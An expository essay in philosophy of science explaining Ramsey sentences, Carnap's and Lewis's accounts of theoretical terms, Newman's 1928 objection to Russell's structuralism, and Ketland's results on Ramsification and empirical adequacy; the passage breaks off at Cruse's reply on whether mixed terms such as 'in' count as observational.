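# Ramsey Sentences, Newman's Objection and Defining Values by Their Role in a Predictive Model

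## How can a word be defined by its role in a theory?

A Ramsey sentence is a theory with its unfamiliar words replaced by variables. Instead of claiming that electrons do such and such, one claims that there are things that do such and such. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched the idea in 1929, and philosophers have since used it to explain how a new word can get its meaning from the theory that introduces it. The idea has a well-known difficulty, which the mathematician Max Newman had raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. One can arrange almost any large enough collection of things in almost any pattern, so we learn little from the claim that some things stand in a given pattern. The same difficulty may threaten a more recent proposal that what an agent values is whatever plays a certain role in its predictive model, the probabilistic model it uses to anticipate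 its observations.

New scientific words are hard to define directly in old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* recounts how the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap considered the word "soluble". Suppose "soluble" means that whenever a thing is in water, it dissolves. A block of wood that never touches water then counts as soluble, because there is no time when it is in water and doesn't dissolve. "Electromagnetic field" is even harder to define this way. People learn such words from the theory itself, whose laws connect the words with one another and with things anyone can see.

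### Some logic

Logicians start from a domain, the set of things under discussion. A predicate such as "is a counter" applies to some members of the domain, and the set of those members is its extension. "Is the father of" relates two things, so its extension is a set of ordered pairs, with the father first. Predicates with different meanings can have the same extension. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, repeat a standard example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same animals.

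A structure is a domain together with a list of relations on it, where each relation is only an extension and properties count as one-place relations. For example, a structure might consist of three objects, a, b and c, and one relation that holds from a to b, from b to c and from a to c. Three people of different heights have this structure under "taller than", and three books of different prices have it under "more expensive than". The two cases are isomorphic because we can match the people one to one with the books so that one person is taller than another exactly when the first person's book costs more than the second's. Someone who knew only the structure could not tell whether it belonged to people or to books.

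In elementary logic, a variable stands for a member of the domain. "∀y" means "for every y", and "∃y" means "there is a y such that". Ramsey's construction also needs the variables of second-order logic, which stand for properties and relations, so "∃X" means "there is a property X such that". On the standard reading, any set of members of the domain counts as a property, and any set of ordered pairs of members counts as a relation. The members of a set don't need to have anything in common, and there doesn't need to be a word for them. Much of the trouble that Newman found arises because any such set counts.

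### From a theory to its Ramsey sentence

Suppose a physicist proposes a theory one line long: a counter clicks if and only if some charged particle is in it. The audience knows what counters and clicks are. It has never met the word "charged" and, for the sake of the example, has never heard "in" used of anything so small. In symbols the theory is

∀c [Clicks(c) ↔ ∃y (Charged(y) ∧ In(y, c))]

where c ranges over counters, y ranges over everything in the domain, "Charged" is short for "is a charged particle", ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". "Clicks" is a fixed term: its reference is clear beforehand and it stays where it is. "Charged" and "in" are the theoretical terms. Put variables in their place:

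∀c [Clicks(c) ↔ ∃y (X(y) ∧ R(y, c))]

This is not yet true or false, because nothing tells us what X and R are. It is a condition that a property and a relation may or may not meet together, which is to say a role, and any pair that meets it is a realizer. The last step is to put "there are" in front:

∃X ∃R ∀c [Clicks(c) ↔ ∃y (X(y) ∧ R(y, c))]

The Ramsey sentence of the counter theory is true if there are a property and a relation such that a counter clicks exactly when something with the property bears the relation to it. For example, a laboratory might have two counters, a clicking one with a charged particle in it and a silent one with an uncharged speck in it. The property of being charged and the relation of being in meet this condition, so they are a realizer of the theory and its Ramsey sentence is true.

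Asserting the Ramsey sentence in place of the theory loses no consequences in the fixed vocabulary. To prove this, take any sentence S that contains neither "charged" nor "in". The theory implies its Ramsey sentence, because if charge and containment fit the pattern, something fits it. So if S follows from the Ramsey sentence, it also follows from the theory. Conversely, suppose that S follows from the theory, and consider any situation in which the Ramsey sentence is true. Some pair plays the role there. If we let "charged" and "in" name that pair, the theory is true, and so S is true. Because S contains neither word, it is true in that situation however we read them, so S follows from the Ramsey sentence.

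If we add to the theory that anything charged that is in the left counter at one moment is in the right counter a second later, it follows that the right counter clicks one second after the left one does. The Ramsey sentence of the enlarged theory yields the same prediction, even though it doesn't contain the word "charged". An empiricist who worries about what theoretical words mean can therefore drop them and keep every prediction.

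### Ramsey's reasons

Ramsey wanted to do more than eliminate awkward words. In *Theories*, Ramsey (1929) imagined a man whose only data are that he sees blue, red or nothing, feels his eyes open or close, and steps forward or backward. A theory explains these data by positing a small world of three places in a ring. The first place is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third is blue or red according to no law the man has discovered. A "dictionary" connects this world to the data, so that the man sees blue when he is at a blue place with his eyes open. Laws about the data alone then follow, for instance that he never feels his eyes open twice without feeling them close in between.

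Ramsey found that if the facts are finite in number, one can always define the three places and their colours in terms of the data, but only by long lists of cases in which many of the choices are arbitrary. This is because the theory has more freedom than the data. His example has five unknown functions and only three observed ones, and he thought that useful theories always have such a surplus.

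Arbitrary definitions also make a theory harder to extend. Suppose we define the third place as red whenever nobody has observed it to be blue, and later observations suggest that its colour follows a cycle. The new law is false under the old definition, which makes the place red at every unobserved moment. We would have to change the meaning of the whole theory to add one line to it. Ramsey preferred to write "there are α, β and γ such that", followed by the dictionary and the axioms, so that the new line can be added after the same "there are". He compared the result to a tale that begins "Once upon a time", whose later sentences make complete sense only as part of the tale. A drawback is that "The man is now at place 3" has no meaning of its own on this account. Its meaning is the difference that adding it to the rest of the theory makes to what follows about the data. Ramsey also noted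 that α, β and γ stand for bare extensions, and that for deductions about the data it does not matter whether any meaning lies behind them.

The paper came out in 1931, after Ramsey's death, and philosophers mostly ignored it until the 1950s, according to *Ramsey's Ramsey-sentences* (2009).

### Carnap's division

Carnap was among those who came to it late. He presented the construction at a conference in 1955 as his own recent idea, then read an essay by his friend Carl Hempel that referred to Ramsey, looked up the passage, and found that he had already underlined it. Psillos (2000) tells the story in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* and prints the lecture of December 1959 in which Carnap used the construction in a new way.

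When the physicist announces the counter theory, two things happen at once. The audience learns what "charged" is to mean, and it learns something about the world (or so the physicist hopes). Hempel doubted that anyone could pull these two functions apart. Carnap's answer was to split the theory into its Ramsey sentence and a conditional, now called the Carnap sentence:

Ramsey sentence → theory

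For the counters, the conditional is that if some property and some relation match the clicks in the stated way, then "charged" and "in" name such a property and such a relation. The Ramsey sentence and this conditional are together logically equivalent to the original theory. The Ramsey sentence contains all the factual content in the fixed vocabulary. The conditional contains none, because whatever the counters do, we can choose what the two words name so that it is true. If there is a realizer, we can let the words name it, and if there is none, the "if" clause is false, which makes the conditional true. Carnap could therefore treat the conditional as a convention about words.

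When there are several realizers, the Carnap sentence leaves open which one the words name, and Carnap accepted this. In the same lecture he offered explicit definitions using the mathematician David Hilbert's ε-operator, a symbol that selects some member of a set without specifying which. He argued that physicists want to narrow a word's meaning later by adding further laws, and that a definition that already fixed everything would hinder them.

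### Lewis's definitions

David Lewis thought the arbitrary choice conceded too much to those who regard a theory as a mere device for calculation, because "charged" would then name one of several realizers and nobody could say which. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he proposed that theoretical terms name the realizer of their role if there is exactly one, and otherwise name nothing.

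Lewis's best illustration is the detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). In the drawing room of a country house, a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and much else. His listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, so they have only the story to go on. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then it follows logically that X is Plum, and nobody needs to decide this or adopt it as a simplifying hypothesis.

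Write T[X, R] for the condition that the counter theory places on a property and a relation. Lewis's method then gives

Charged = the X such that ∃R ∀X′ ∀R′ (T[X′, R′] ↔ (X′ = X ∧ R′ = R))

In words, "charged" names the property that, together with some relation, forms the only pair that realizes the theory. A matching formula defines "in". These definitions are not circular, even though the theory explains charge by containment and containment by charge. As Butterfield and Gomes (2020) stress in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, all the theoretical terms are defined at once, and none of them occurs on the right-hand side.

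Some theories have no realizer. Nothing does what chemists once said phlogiston does, so "phlogiston", like "the moon of Venus", names nothing. The word still has a sense, because we know what it would have named had the theory been true. Lewis allowed a theory's terms to name things that fit it imperfectly. If the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, the names should still attach to the three people who come nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near.

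Lewis compared the terms of a theory with several realizers to "the moon of Mars", which fails to pick out one thing because Mars has two moons. Suppose the detective's story fits Plum, Peacock and Mustard but fits Green, White and Scarlet just as well. Lewis would say that the story is false and its names refer to nothing. On his view, someone who asserts a theory asserts that it has exactly one realizer, while the Ramsey sentence requires only at least one. He admitted that this was a hypothesis about how people use words, and that one could test it by asking what the audience would conclude on learning of the second trio. If they still called the story true, Carnap would be right rather than Lewis.

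The demand for a unique realizer is strict, and it would be unreasonable if no theory could meet it. Lewis's defence relies on his choice of fixed terms. Carnap's fixed terms were observation terms such as "blue" or "warmer than", but Lewis's include any word that people understood before the theory was introduced, whether it is a mathematical term, a causal term or a connective like "because". The philosopher John Winnie had announced a proof that no scientific theory has a unique realizer. Lewis called the proof sound but said that it didn't contradict any of his claims. Winnie had let the extension of a familiar phrase such as "is bigger than" vary among unobservable things from one realizer to the next. Most of the realizers he obtained this way were not realizers in Lewis's sense, which keeps every old word fixed. Lewis replied that we already understand "bigger" and may hold it fixed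 for atoms as well as for observable things.

Researchers can sometimes show that only one thing fits a role. A biologist might posit a hormone as the unknown substance that certain cells secrete and that regulates a certain reaction, and biochemists might later establish that only one substance does both. Butterfield and Gomes give an example from special relativity, where one can prove that exactly one relation meets the conditions most people would attach to "simultaneous", given the facts about which events can affect which.

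Lewis mainly wanted to apply this method to the mind. He treated common-sense platitudes about pain, belief and desire as a theory in which each mental word names whatever state has the right causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Others have since extended the method to moral words. In each case, the definition works only if exactly one thing fills the role.

In the laboratory with two counters, let X be the set whose only member is the uncharged speck in the silent counter, and let R hold only between that speck and the clicking counter. This pair satisfies the Ramsey sentence as well as charge and containment do. Since more than one pair satisfies it, "charged" names nothing there by Lewis's rule. He would surely object that "in" is an old word and should have kept its meaning. Holding "in" fixed rules out the speck, but other rivals remain. The set containing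 the charged particle and the Moon does as well as the set containing the particle alone, since the Moon is in neither counter. Lewis expected anyone who held only observation terms fixed to have trouble with multiple realizers, and remarked in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that "his project and his troubles are not mine". Newman's 1928 argument concerns a more extreme case, in which no term is held fixed.

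## What did Newman show about knowing only the structure of the world?

Newman was replying to *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), in which Bertrand Russell asked how physics, which deals largely with things nobody perceives, can rest on what people see and hear. Russell called the items of experience, such as a patch of colour or a noise, percepts. He held that the world consists of events and that percepts are a small part of them. On his causal theory of perception, a percept comes at the end of a chain of events that starts outside the body. We are not directly aware of the earlier events and have to infer what they are like.

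Russell's evidence for unperceived events was the way percepts fit together. When several people look at a table, their percepts differ roughly according to the laws of perspective, and we can arrange them around a centre, where common sense puts the table. Russell supposed that other events fill the places where nobody is standing. Newman compared this to a large white screen on which a red pattern appears wherever someone treats a small patch. If the revealed parts of the pattern all fit a set of concentric circles, we can reasonably infer that the circles are complete, even if nobody can treat the rest of the screen.

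Russell inferred what the unperceived events are like from the principle that differences in percepts imply differences in their causes. For example, someone who hears two notes at once has received two physically different stimuli. We may assume that the causes of notes form a series that matches the series of pitches, but not that the cause of a high note is itself high. Similarly, we can use the difference between blue and red in inferences about their causes, but not the blueness of blue. If one person saw red wherever another saw green, and vice versa, nobody could find out, and it would make no difference to physics. Russell concluded that "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

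The principle works in one direction only, because different causes can produce the same percept. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he frowns, and one of two glasses of water that look alike may cause typhoid. The unperceived world therefore has at least as much structure as our percepts, and probably more.

Russell used "sameness of structure" to mean isomorphism, such as that between an accurate map and its region, or between a gramophone record and its music. His view was attractive because it answered the old complaint that we cannot know the causes of our percepts. Newman compared the knowledge we would have of them to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people.

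### Why some relation always fits

Newman knew Russell's theory well. He had attended the lectures in which Russell presented parts of it and had helped with two of the book's chapters (Grattan-Guinness 2012, *Logic, Topology and Physics*). He read his criticism to a Cambridge society in December 1927 and published it the following April.

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) introduced structure with a map of acquaintances. The map has a dot for each person in any group of people, and a line between two dots whenever those two people know each other. The map has the same structure as the group. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair know each other, the map is a ring.

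If we rub out the lines, the remaining dots have no structure, because only a relation can give them one. It doesn't help to say that the dots have the structure of a ring under some relation or other, because a short proof shows that such a relation always exists.

Let W be a structure with domain U and relation R, and let A be any set with exactly as many members as U. There is then a one-to-one matching f from the members of U to the members of A. Define a relation R′ on A by carrying R across:

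R′ = {(f(u), f(v)) : (u, v) ∈ R}

Two members of A stand in R′ exactly when their partners in U stand in R. This makes the pairing an isomorphism, so A has the structure W under R′. The same construction works for relations among three or more things and for several relations at once. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a version for sets with more members than U, where part of the set has the structure W and the remaining members stand in no relation.

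For example, the set of pairs (Moon, teaspoon), (teaspoon, Thames) and (Moon, Thames) is a relation with the same structure as "taller than" among three people of different heights. The Moon doesn't have to affect the teaspoon in any way. Russell's logic treated a relation as a class of pairs, so he could not easily object to counting this set as one.

Newman took Russell to hold that all we can say about the unperceived world is that there is a relation R under which it has the structure W. The theorem implies that this claim is true if and only if the world contains the right number of events. Apart from what we could work out by logic alone, we would know only how many events there are.

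Newman thought that some claims about structure have content. He pointed out that the London Underground is best drawn in two stages, first a plan of each station and then a map that shows each station as a single dot. We could express this by saying that the Underground consists of atoms, which might not be true of another network of passages. Newman thought that "matter consists of atoms" is a similar claim, and a true one. But the claim about the Underground describes the arrangement of passages and tunnels, and we know what those are. If it said only that some relation arranges the same parts in clusters, it would be true of any large enough collection of parts.

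Russell might have named his relation. Newman supposed that it was "causal continuity", so that events near each other on the map of the world are causally continuous. The name doesn't help if it only means "whatever relation gives the world the structure W". If it means more, we know something about the world besides its structure.

### Real relations and important ones

An obvious protest is that a list of pairs such as the one with the Moon and the teaspoon is not a genuine relation. Newman considered this defence at length. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it holds between. His example has four objects, a, α, β and γ, and the pattern to produce is a star, with a at the centre and a line to each of the others. The condition

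x is a, and y is α or β or γ

produces the star, but it only lists the pairs, so the relation is fictitious. A defender of Russell could say that a real relation gives the world its structure, and that real relations don't come in every pattern.

Newman conceded that if we know nothing about some objects except that they exist, we can't prove that real relations of every pattern hold among them. We couldn't even name the objects, because we couldn't explain which one "this" refers to. But the defender also claims to know that some real relation gives the events the structure W, and Newman used that claim to name the events. We can draw W on paper with distinguishable dots, then give each event the name of its dot.

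To fill in his example, suppose that W is a row, with each of four events immediately before the next, and that the dots from left to right are a, α, β and γ. The earliest event is then a, the next is α, and so on. Now take the relation that holds from one event to another when the first has a Latin letter for its name and the second has a Greek one. It holds from a to each of the other three and between no other pairs, so it produces the star. It is also not fictitious by Newman's definition, since we can describe it without listing its pairs. (Newman's own wording was "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which holds in both directions and so matches his list only if the lines of the star have no direction.)

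A similar trick works for other numbers of events and other patterns. The defender can say that a real relation puts the four events in a row, but another real relation puts them in a star, and others put them in every other pattern that four things allow. Requiring the relation to be real therefore doesn't rule out any of these patterns.

Newman agreed that a relation based on alphabets is trivial, but said that a defender who dismisses it for that reason must rely on a distinction between trivial and important relations. Russell had used the word "important" in a similar way when discussing geometry. If each point is taken to be the series of its coordinates, geometry becomes a theory about sets of numbers and all its theorems come out true, but Russell said that the important interpretation is the one that makes geometry part of physics. Newman accepted this because we can pick out that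 interpretation by its connection with our percepts. We have no such test for relations among unperceived events, because all we know about the candidates is which pattern they produce, and they all produce the same one. Importance would have to be one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of the things that make up the world, which Newman thought absurd.

Newman gave little argument for calling it absurd, and this is probably the weakest step in the paper. If "important" means important to people, he is clearly right, since human interests are not part of events that nobody perceives. He is less clearly right if it means that some relations mark real likenesses among things, as David Lewis later said of his natural properties. Newman also replied that even if there were a special class of relations, Russell would need evidence that some patterns are not produced by any relation in the class.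 Otherwise "a relation of the special class produces W" might be true whatever the world was like. He added that our experience with familiar objects would lead us to expect relations in the class to produce every pattern.

*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes preferring the structure that people found first, which avoids the appeal to importance. Nobody could have devised the alphabet relation without already having the map of W, so it is derivative and we can dispense with it. This deals with the alphabets, but W comes first because of how people gathered their observations, and someone who knows how the observations came about knows more than a structure.

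### The price of a known relation

Newman concluded that to know more about the unperceived world than that it exists, we must know at least one relation directly. He proposed "causal proximity", which holds between two events that are next to each other in space and time, or that overlap. We would have to understand what this means for events nobody perceives, without defining it through structure. The claim that unperceived events have the structure W under causal proximity would then be substantive. Four events that form a row under that relation do not also form a star under it, so we could be wrong about which structure they have.

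This takes away much of what made Russell's theory attractive. We first learn what proximity is from pairs of percepts, such as two patches of colour side by side, and we would have to extend the idea to apply it inside atoms. We could then doubt whether the extended idea means anything. Phenomenalists, who believe in other people's percepts but not in events that nobody perceives, face less difficulty because they only posit more things of a kind we already know. An idealist may also ask why, if we can know causal proximity directly, we can't know other non-structural facts about the world in the same way. Newman thought that the amended theory was important, but that it would take much more argument to show that it was true.

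### What Russell conceded

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928, in a letter that Grattan-Guinness prints with the rest of their exchange. He agreed that his statements that we know only the structure of the physical world were "either false or trivial", and said he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself. But he said he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space-time and can be "co-punctual", meaning roughly that they overlap in a common region. He thought that we can perceive this relation. He had not yet worked out how far this would answer Newman's objection, and he asked whether Newman had any positive ideas.

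In his May answer, Newman was cautious even about the repair he had suggested in print. He was not sure that "causal proximity" between unperceived events had a definite meaning. He preferred to start from the idea of one event following another, which he felt he understood directly even when nobody perceives the events. Spatial separation seemed to him to come from the character of our percepts, so we could not simply apply it to what we don't perceive.

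Russell invited Newman to Cornwall to discuss it, but the visit seems not to have happened. In September Newman wrote again, this time with enthusiasm for a kind of structural physics. He speculated that space-time might be a mosaic of four-dimensional cells and that everything in physics might result from how they fit together. He still had a "chief grumble" about events, which Russell had used to explain how light passes from one electron to another. Newman asked whether events shouldn't have some property of their own, apart from their relation to the phenomena they explain. Russell seems never to have answered.

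In his letter, Russell agreed that a purely structural claim gives only the number of things in the world, but added in brackets that this is less trivial than it seems if, as is not improbable, the number is finite. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a "not" is missing and that Russell meant "not finite".

Landini's reason concerns well-orderings, arrangements in a line such that every non-empty selection of members has a first member. Any two well-orderings of ten things have the same structure, because each has a first member, a second, and so on up to a tenth. Well-orderings of an infinite collection can differ in structure. We can put the whole numbers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., which has no last member, or in the order 1, 2, 3, ..., 0, whose last member is 0. Russell had used well-orderings in the book to construct points out of events.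 If he had them in mind when he wrote the letter, he would have thought that the number of events settles their structure if it is finite but leaves something to discover if it is infinite.

This is ingenious, but the evidence is thin. Landini admits that the typed letter shows no sign of a missing word, although Russell corrected it by hand. The sentence also makes sense as it stands, since saying that the world contains some particular finite number of events is a substantial claim. Newman's theorem also applies in the infinite case. The whole numbers have both orderings, so if all we know is that some relation puts infinitely many events in a line with a last member, we know nothing about how the events are really arranged. At most, Landini has explained how Russell understood the objection.

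Scholars also disagree about whether Russell changed his mind. Votsis holds that he gave up the purely structural view. Landini thinks he kept it and conceded only that we also know that different percepts have different causes. Pashby argues in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* that Newman had merely exposed an ambiguity, which Russell could clear up because he already held that we perceive some relations. Elkind and Shipley, in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*, trace this view back to 1912, when Russell wrote that we are directly acquainted with some relations of space and time. In 1948 Russell wrote that a claim about the geometry of space-time has empirical content only if experience supplies the ordering relation. Whether or not he had changed his mind, this is very close to Newman's amended theory.

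### A number or a pattern

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim that we know only structure. Suppose an investigator studies four people she can't see and reports that they form a ring. She might mean that the four form a ring under some relation or other. That is true of any four people, so we learn only that there are four of them. Her report is then a Ramsey sentence with no fixed terms.

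She might instead mean that their acquaintances form a ring, although she can't say who is who. This is informative because it rules out a star and a group in which everybody knows everybody. Her report would stay true if we replaced the people with four others who had the same pattern of acquaintance. If Russell's structural knowledge is like this, it is not trivial. Lutz concludes that Newman's objection then only restates structural realism, the view that we learn the structure of the world from science, but not what the things in it are.

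Russell surely intended a claim with this much content, but it is hard to state within his limits. The investigator's report is informative because she used the word "acquaintances". If we replace that word with "some relation", we again learn only the number four.

Votsis tries to keep the content without naming the relation. He grants that merely saying a relation with a certain structure exists is uninformative, but replies that scientists find the structure by observation and ascribe it to a particular physical system. He compares this to counting two piles of 133 and 123 objects. We can work out the sum in advance by arithmetic, but someone who counts the objects still learns something about the piles. The comparison is fair in that a different pile could give a different count, but it depends on our being able to point to the piles. For unperceived events, Votsis relies on Russell's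 assumption that they stand in relations that mirror those among the things we observe, so the link with observation picks out the system. To state such a link, we have to keep some words instead of replacing them all with variables. The theories in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) have fixed observation terms, and anyone who asserts the Ramsey sentence of such a theory is committed to more than a claim about how many objects there are.

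## What does a Ramsey sentence say once observation terms are held fixed?

Suppose a theory consists of two laws: all copper things have free electrons, and all things with free electrons conduct electricity. Anyone can check what is copper and what conducts, so those two terms stay fixed. "Has free electrons" is the theoretical term, and the Ramsey sentence is

∃X [∀x (Copper(x) → X(x)) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → Conducts(x))]

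The Ramsey sentence is true exactly when all copper things conduct. If every copper thing has some property that only conductors have, then every copper thing conducts. Conversely, if every copper thing conducts, we can let X be the property of being copper. A single piece of copper that doesn't conduct would make the Ramsey sentence false, however many objects there are in the world.

In *Ramseyfication and structural realism* (2004), Zahar uses an example of this form against the common view that a Ramsey sentence conveys only how many things there are. Newman showed that this view is correct for theories without fixed terms, but most scientific theories contain fixed terms such as "copper". Even Jeffrey Ketland, a logician who thinks Newman's objection succeeds against Zahar, calls the common view a mistake. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), he says the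 real objection is that a Ramsey sentence adds almost nothing to the claim that its theory is right about observable things.

### Between realism and empiricism

The objection matters because some philosophers have used Ramsey sentences to explain what science teaches us about things nobody can observe. Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least roughly true, including what they imply about electrons and fields. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Their opponents point to successful theories that scientists later gave up. In the nineteenth century, for example, Augustin Fresnel made good predictions by treating light as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced Fresnel's, and physicists no longer believe in the ether.

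In 1989 John Worrall proposed a position that takes both arguments seriously. He said that more than correct predictions survived the change from Fresnel to Maxwell, but less than an account of what light is. The continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives an example from chemistry. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but the chemists who believed in it already classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse. Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this classification. On Worrall's version of structural realism, we should believe what successful theories imply about structure and suspend judgment about the nature of the things that have it. Worrall's *Miracles and Models* (2007) adds that this is the strongest claim we can reasonably make about those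 theories.

Bas van Fraassen had already proposed a more cautious view, constructive empiricism, in 1980. It takes words such as "electron" literally but holds that someone who accepts a theory only needs to believe that it is empirically adequate, that is, right about everything observable. Worrall wanted to believe more than van Fraassen but less than a full realist. To say how much more, he needed a definition of structure, and in 2001 he and Zahar proposed that a theory's Ramsey sentence captures its structure. This is appealing because the Ramsey sentence of Maxwell's theory, for example, keeps all his equations but replaces the terms for the electric and magnetic fields with variables, so it doesn't commit us to any view of what the fields are.

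William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman had already argued in 1985 that such a proposal fails. Turning theoretical terms into variables, they wrote in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, "trivializes physics". If a consistent theory's observational consequences are all true and there are enough objects, they said, then mathematics alone proves the theory's Ramsey sentence. Experiments would still matter because they test the observational consequences, but nothing would remain to discover about the unobservable world except its size.

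### Ketland's theorem

Demopoulos and Friedman gave this argument in a few sentences. To see whether it was right, Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, set up a framework that separates the observable from the unobservable throughout. It has two domains, D_O for observable objects, such as counters, and D_T for unobservable ones, such as particles. There are also three kinds of relation, where properties again count as one-place relations:

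- Observational relations (O) hold only among observable objects. Clicking is one.
- Mixed relations (M) hold between observable and unobservable objects, as "in" does when a particle is in a counter.
- Theoretical relations (T) hold only among unobservable objects. Charge is one.

Ketland writes a theory as Θ(O, M, T). To form its Ramsey sentence he replaces both the mixed and the theoretical terms with variables:

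∃Y ∃Z Θ(O, Y, Z)

The variables Y and Z range over all relations of the right kind, however arbitrary. The sentence also keeps its ordinary variables for unobservable objects, so we can still use it to claim, for example, that there are three unobservable things, but not that they are electrons.

A model of a theory is a structure in which the theory is true. It can consist of anything, including numbers. Suppose Θ has a model with domains D₁ and D₂ and relations R_O, R_M and R_T. Ketland calls the model empirically correct if its observable part, D₁ with R_O, is isomorphic to the real observable world, D_O with O. He proves that the Ramsey sentence of Θ is true if and only if Θ has an empirically correct model in which D₂ has exactly as many members as D_T.

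One direction is immediate. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the real objects, together with the real observational relations, make Θ true. The real objects with all these relations are then a model of Θ. Its observable part and unobservable domain are the real ones, so the unobservable domain has the right size.

For the other direction, start with a model that meets both conditions. Because it is empirically correct, there is a one-to-one matching φ from D₁ to D_O that preserves the observational relations. Because D₂ is the right size, there is also a one-to-one matching ψ from D₂ to D_T, and any such matching will do. Now carry the other relations across to the real world. For two-place mixed relations and one-place theoretical ones, the definitions are

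M* = {(φ(x), ψ(y)) : (x, y) ∈ R_M}

T* = {ψ(y) : y ∈ R_T}

and relations with more places work in the same way. Together φ and ψ are an isomorphism between the model and the real objects under O, M* and T*. Isomorphic structures make the same sentences true, so Θ is true of the real objects under these relations. Some relations therefore make Θ true, which is all that the Ramsey sentence requires.

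This is Newman's construction, except that he could match the objects in any way he liked, and here φ has to respect facts such as which counters click. But nothing restricts ψ, so it doesn't matter which unobservable thing gets which theoretical property.

### Clicks without particles

The counter theory shows how little this leaves. Its Ramsey sentence was

∃X ∃R ∀c [Clicks(c) ↔ ∃y (X(y) ∧ R(y, c))]

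Choose any one unobservable thing e, such as a neutron on the far side of the Moon. Let X be the set {e}, and let R pair e with each counter that clicks. Then e has the property X and bears R to every clicking counter, and nothing with X bears R to a silent one, so the Ramsey sentence is true whatever the pattern of clicks.

The real particles could be anywhere. Perhaps the left counter is empty and clicks because of a loose wire, while the right counter is full of charged particles but silent because its battery is flat. The counter theory is then wrong about both counters, but its Ramsey sentence is still true because of the neutron. The Ramsey sentence is a very weak claim, but the theory itself doesn't imply anything about which counters click either.

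The Ramsey sentence gains content when the theory makes predictions. Once we add the earlier law that charged particles travel from the left counter to the right one in a second, the Ramsey sentence is false unless the right counter clicks a second after the left one. If it does, the neutron can again play the role of a charged particle. We only need a relation that pairs the neutron with each counter at the times when that counter clicks. The neutron then satisfies the new law because the clicks follow the predicted pattern. The added law therefore gives us information about the clicks, but none about what causes them.

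The Ramsey sentence can also require a minimum number of unobservable things. Suppose we instead add to the original theory that no charged particle is in two counters at once. If 200 counters click together, one neutron is no longer enough, and the Ramsey sentence requires at least 200 such things. They could be neutrons or specks of dust too small to see. Ketland's condition on size covers requirements of this kind, and it is the only part of the Ramsey sentence's content that a constructive empiricist might not already accept.

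### True predictions are not always enough

Ketland's theorem differs from Demopoulos and Friedman's claim, which required only that the theory's observational consequences be true. Ketland calls this weak empirical adequacy, and he counts only consequences stated in a simple language that has observation terms and variables for observable objects, but no variables for sets of them. A theory is fully empirically adequate if it has an empirically correct model. This is closer to van Fraassen's definition, which requires all the phenomena to fit inside some model of the theory.

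Full adequacy implies weak adequacy. Any consequence of the theory is true in all its models, including the empirically correct one. If the consequence is only about observable objects, it is also true of the real ones, because the observable part of that model is isomorphic to the observable part of the world.

The converse fails, and we can adapt an example that Ketland credits to the logician Johan van Benthem to see why. Imagine an endless row of counters, with a first counter, a second, a third and so on. A theory describes this row correctly and adds three laws about particles:

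- Some counter has a particle in it.
- The first counter doesn't.
- If a counter has no particle in it, neither does the next one.

No arrangement of particles satisfies these laws. The first counter is empty, so the second is too, and so on for every counter in the row. Reinterpreting "particle" and "in" doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to any set of things and any relation, so the Ramsey sentence is false.

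Yet every observational consequence of the theory is true. Consider a longer row, with further counters that lie beyond all of the first, second, third and so on. Some such row makes exactly the same sentences of the simple language true as the real row does. We can satisfy the laws in it by putting a particle in each of the further counters, because we never reach those by moving one step at a time from the first. The longer row is then a model of the theory, so the theory's observational consequences are true in it, and therefore also true of the real row. But the model isn't empirically correct, because the real row has no such further counters.

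Ketland's own example in the 2004 paper is a theory of truth added to ordinary arithmetic. One can prove in the theory that some number meets a certain condition, and also prove for each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it doesn't. But all the theory's purely arithmetical consequences are true.

These examples need infinitely many objects. *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* (Ketland 2009) shows that the original claim is correct if the domain is finite, in a version of the framework with a single domain for all objects. A single sentence can then describe the whole pattern of observational relations, including how many objects there are. If all the theory's observational consequences are true, the theory can't imply that this description is false. The theory therefore has a model that fits the description, and any such model is isomorphic to the real pattern.

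So Demopoulos and Friedman were slightly wrong, but the correction doesn't help structural realists much. In the endless row, the Ramsey sentence is false because of how the counters are arranged. Counters are observable, so a constructive empiricist would reject the theory for the same reason.

### Is "in" an observation term?

The neutron could take the place of the charged particles only because the mixed term "in" had been replaced with a variable. Ketland says he had seen no explicit discussion of how to treat mixed terms, and he replaced them with variables "pending further clarification". In reply, the philosopher Pierre Cruse argued that mixed terms should count as observational and stay fixed.

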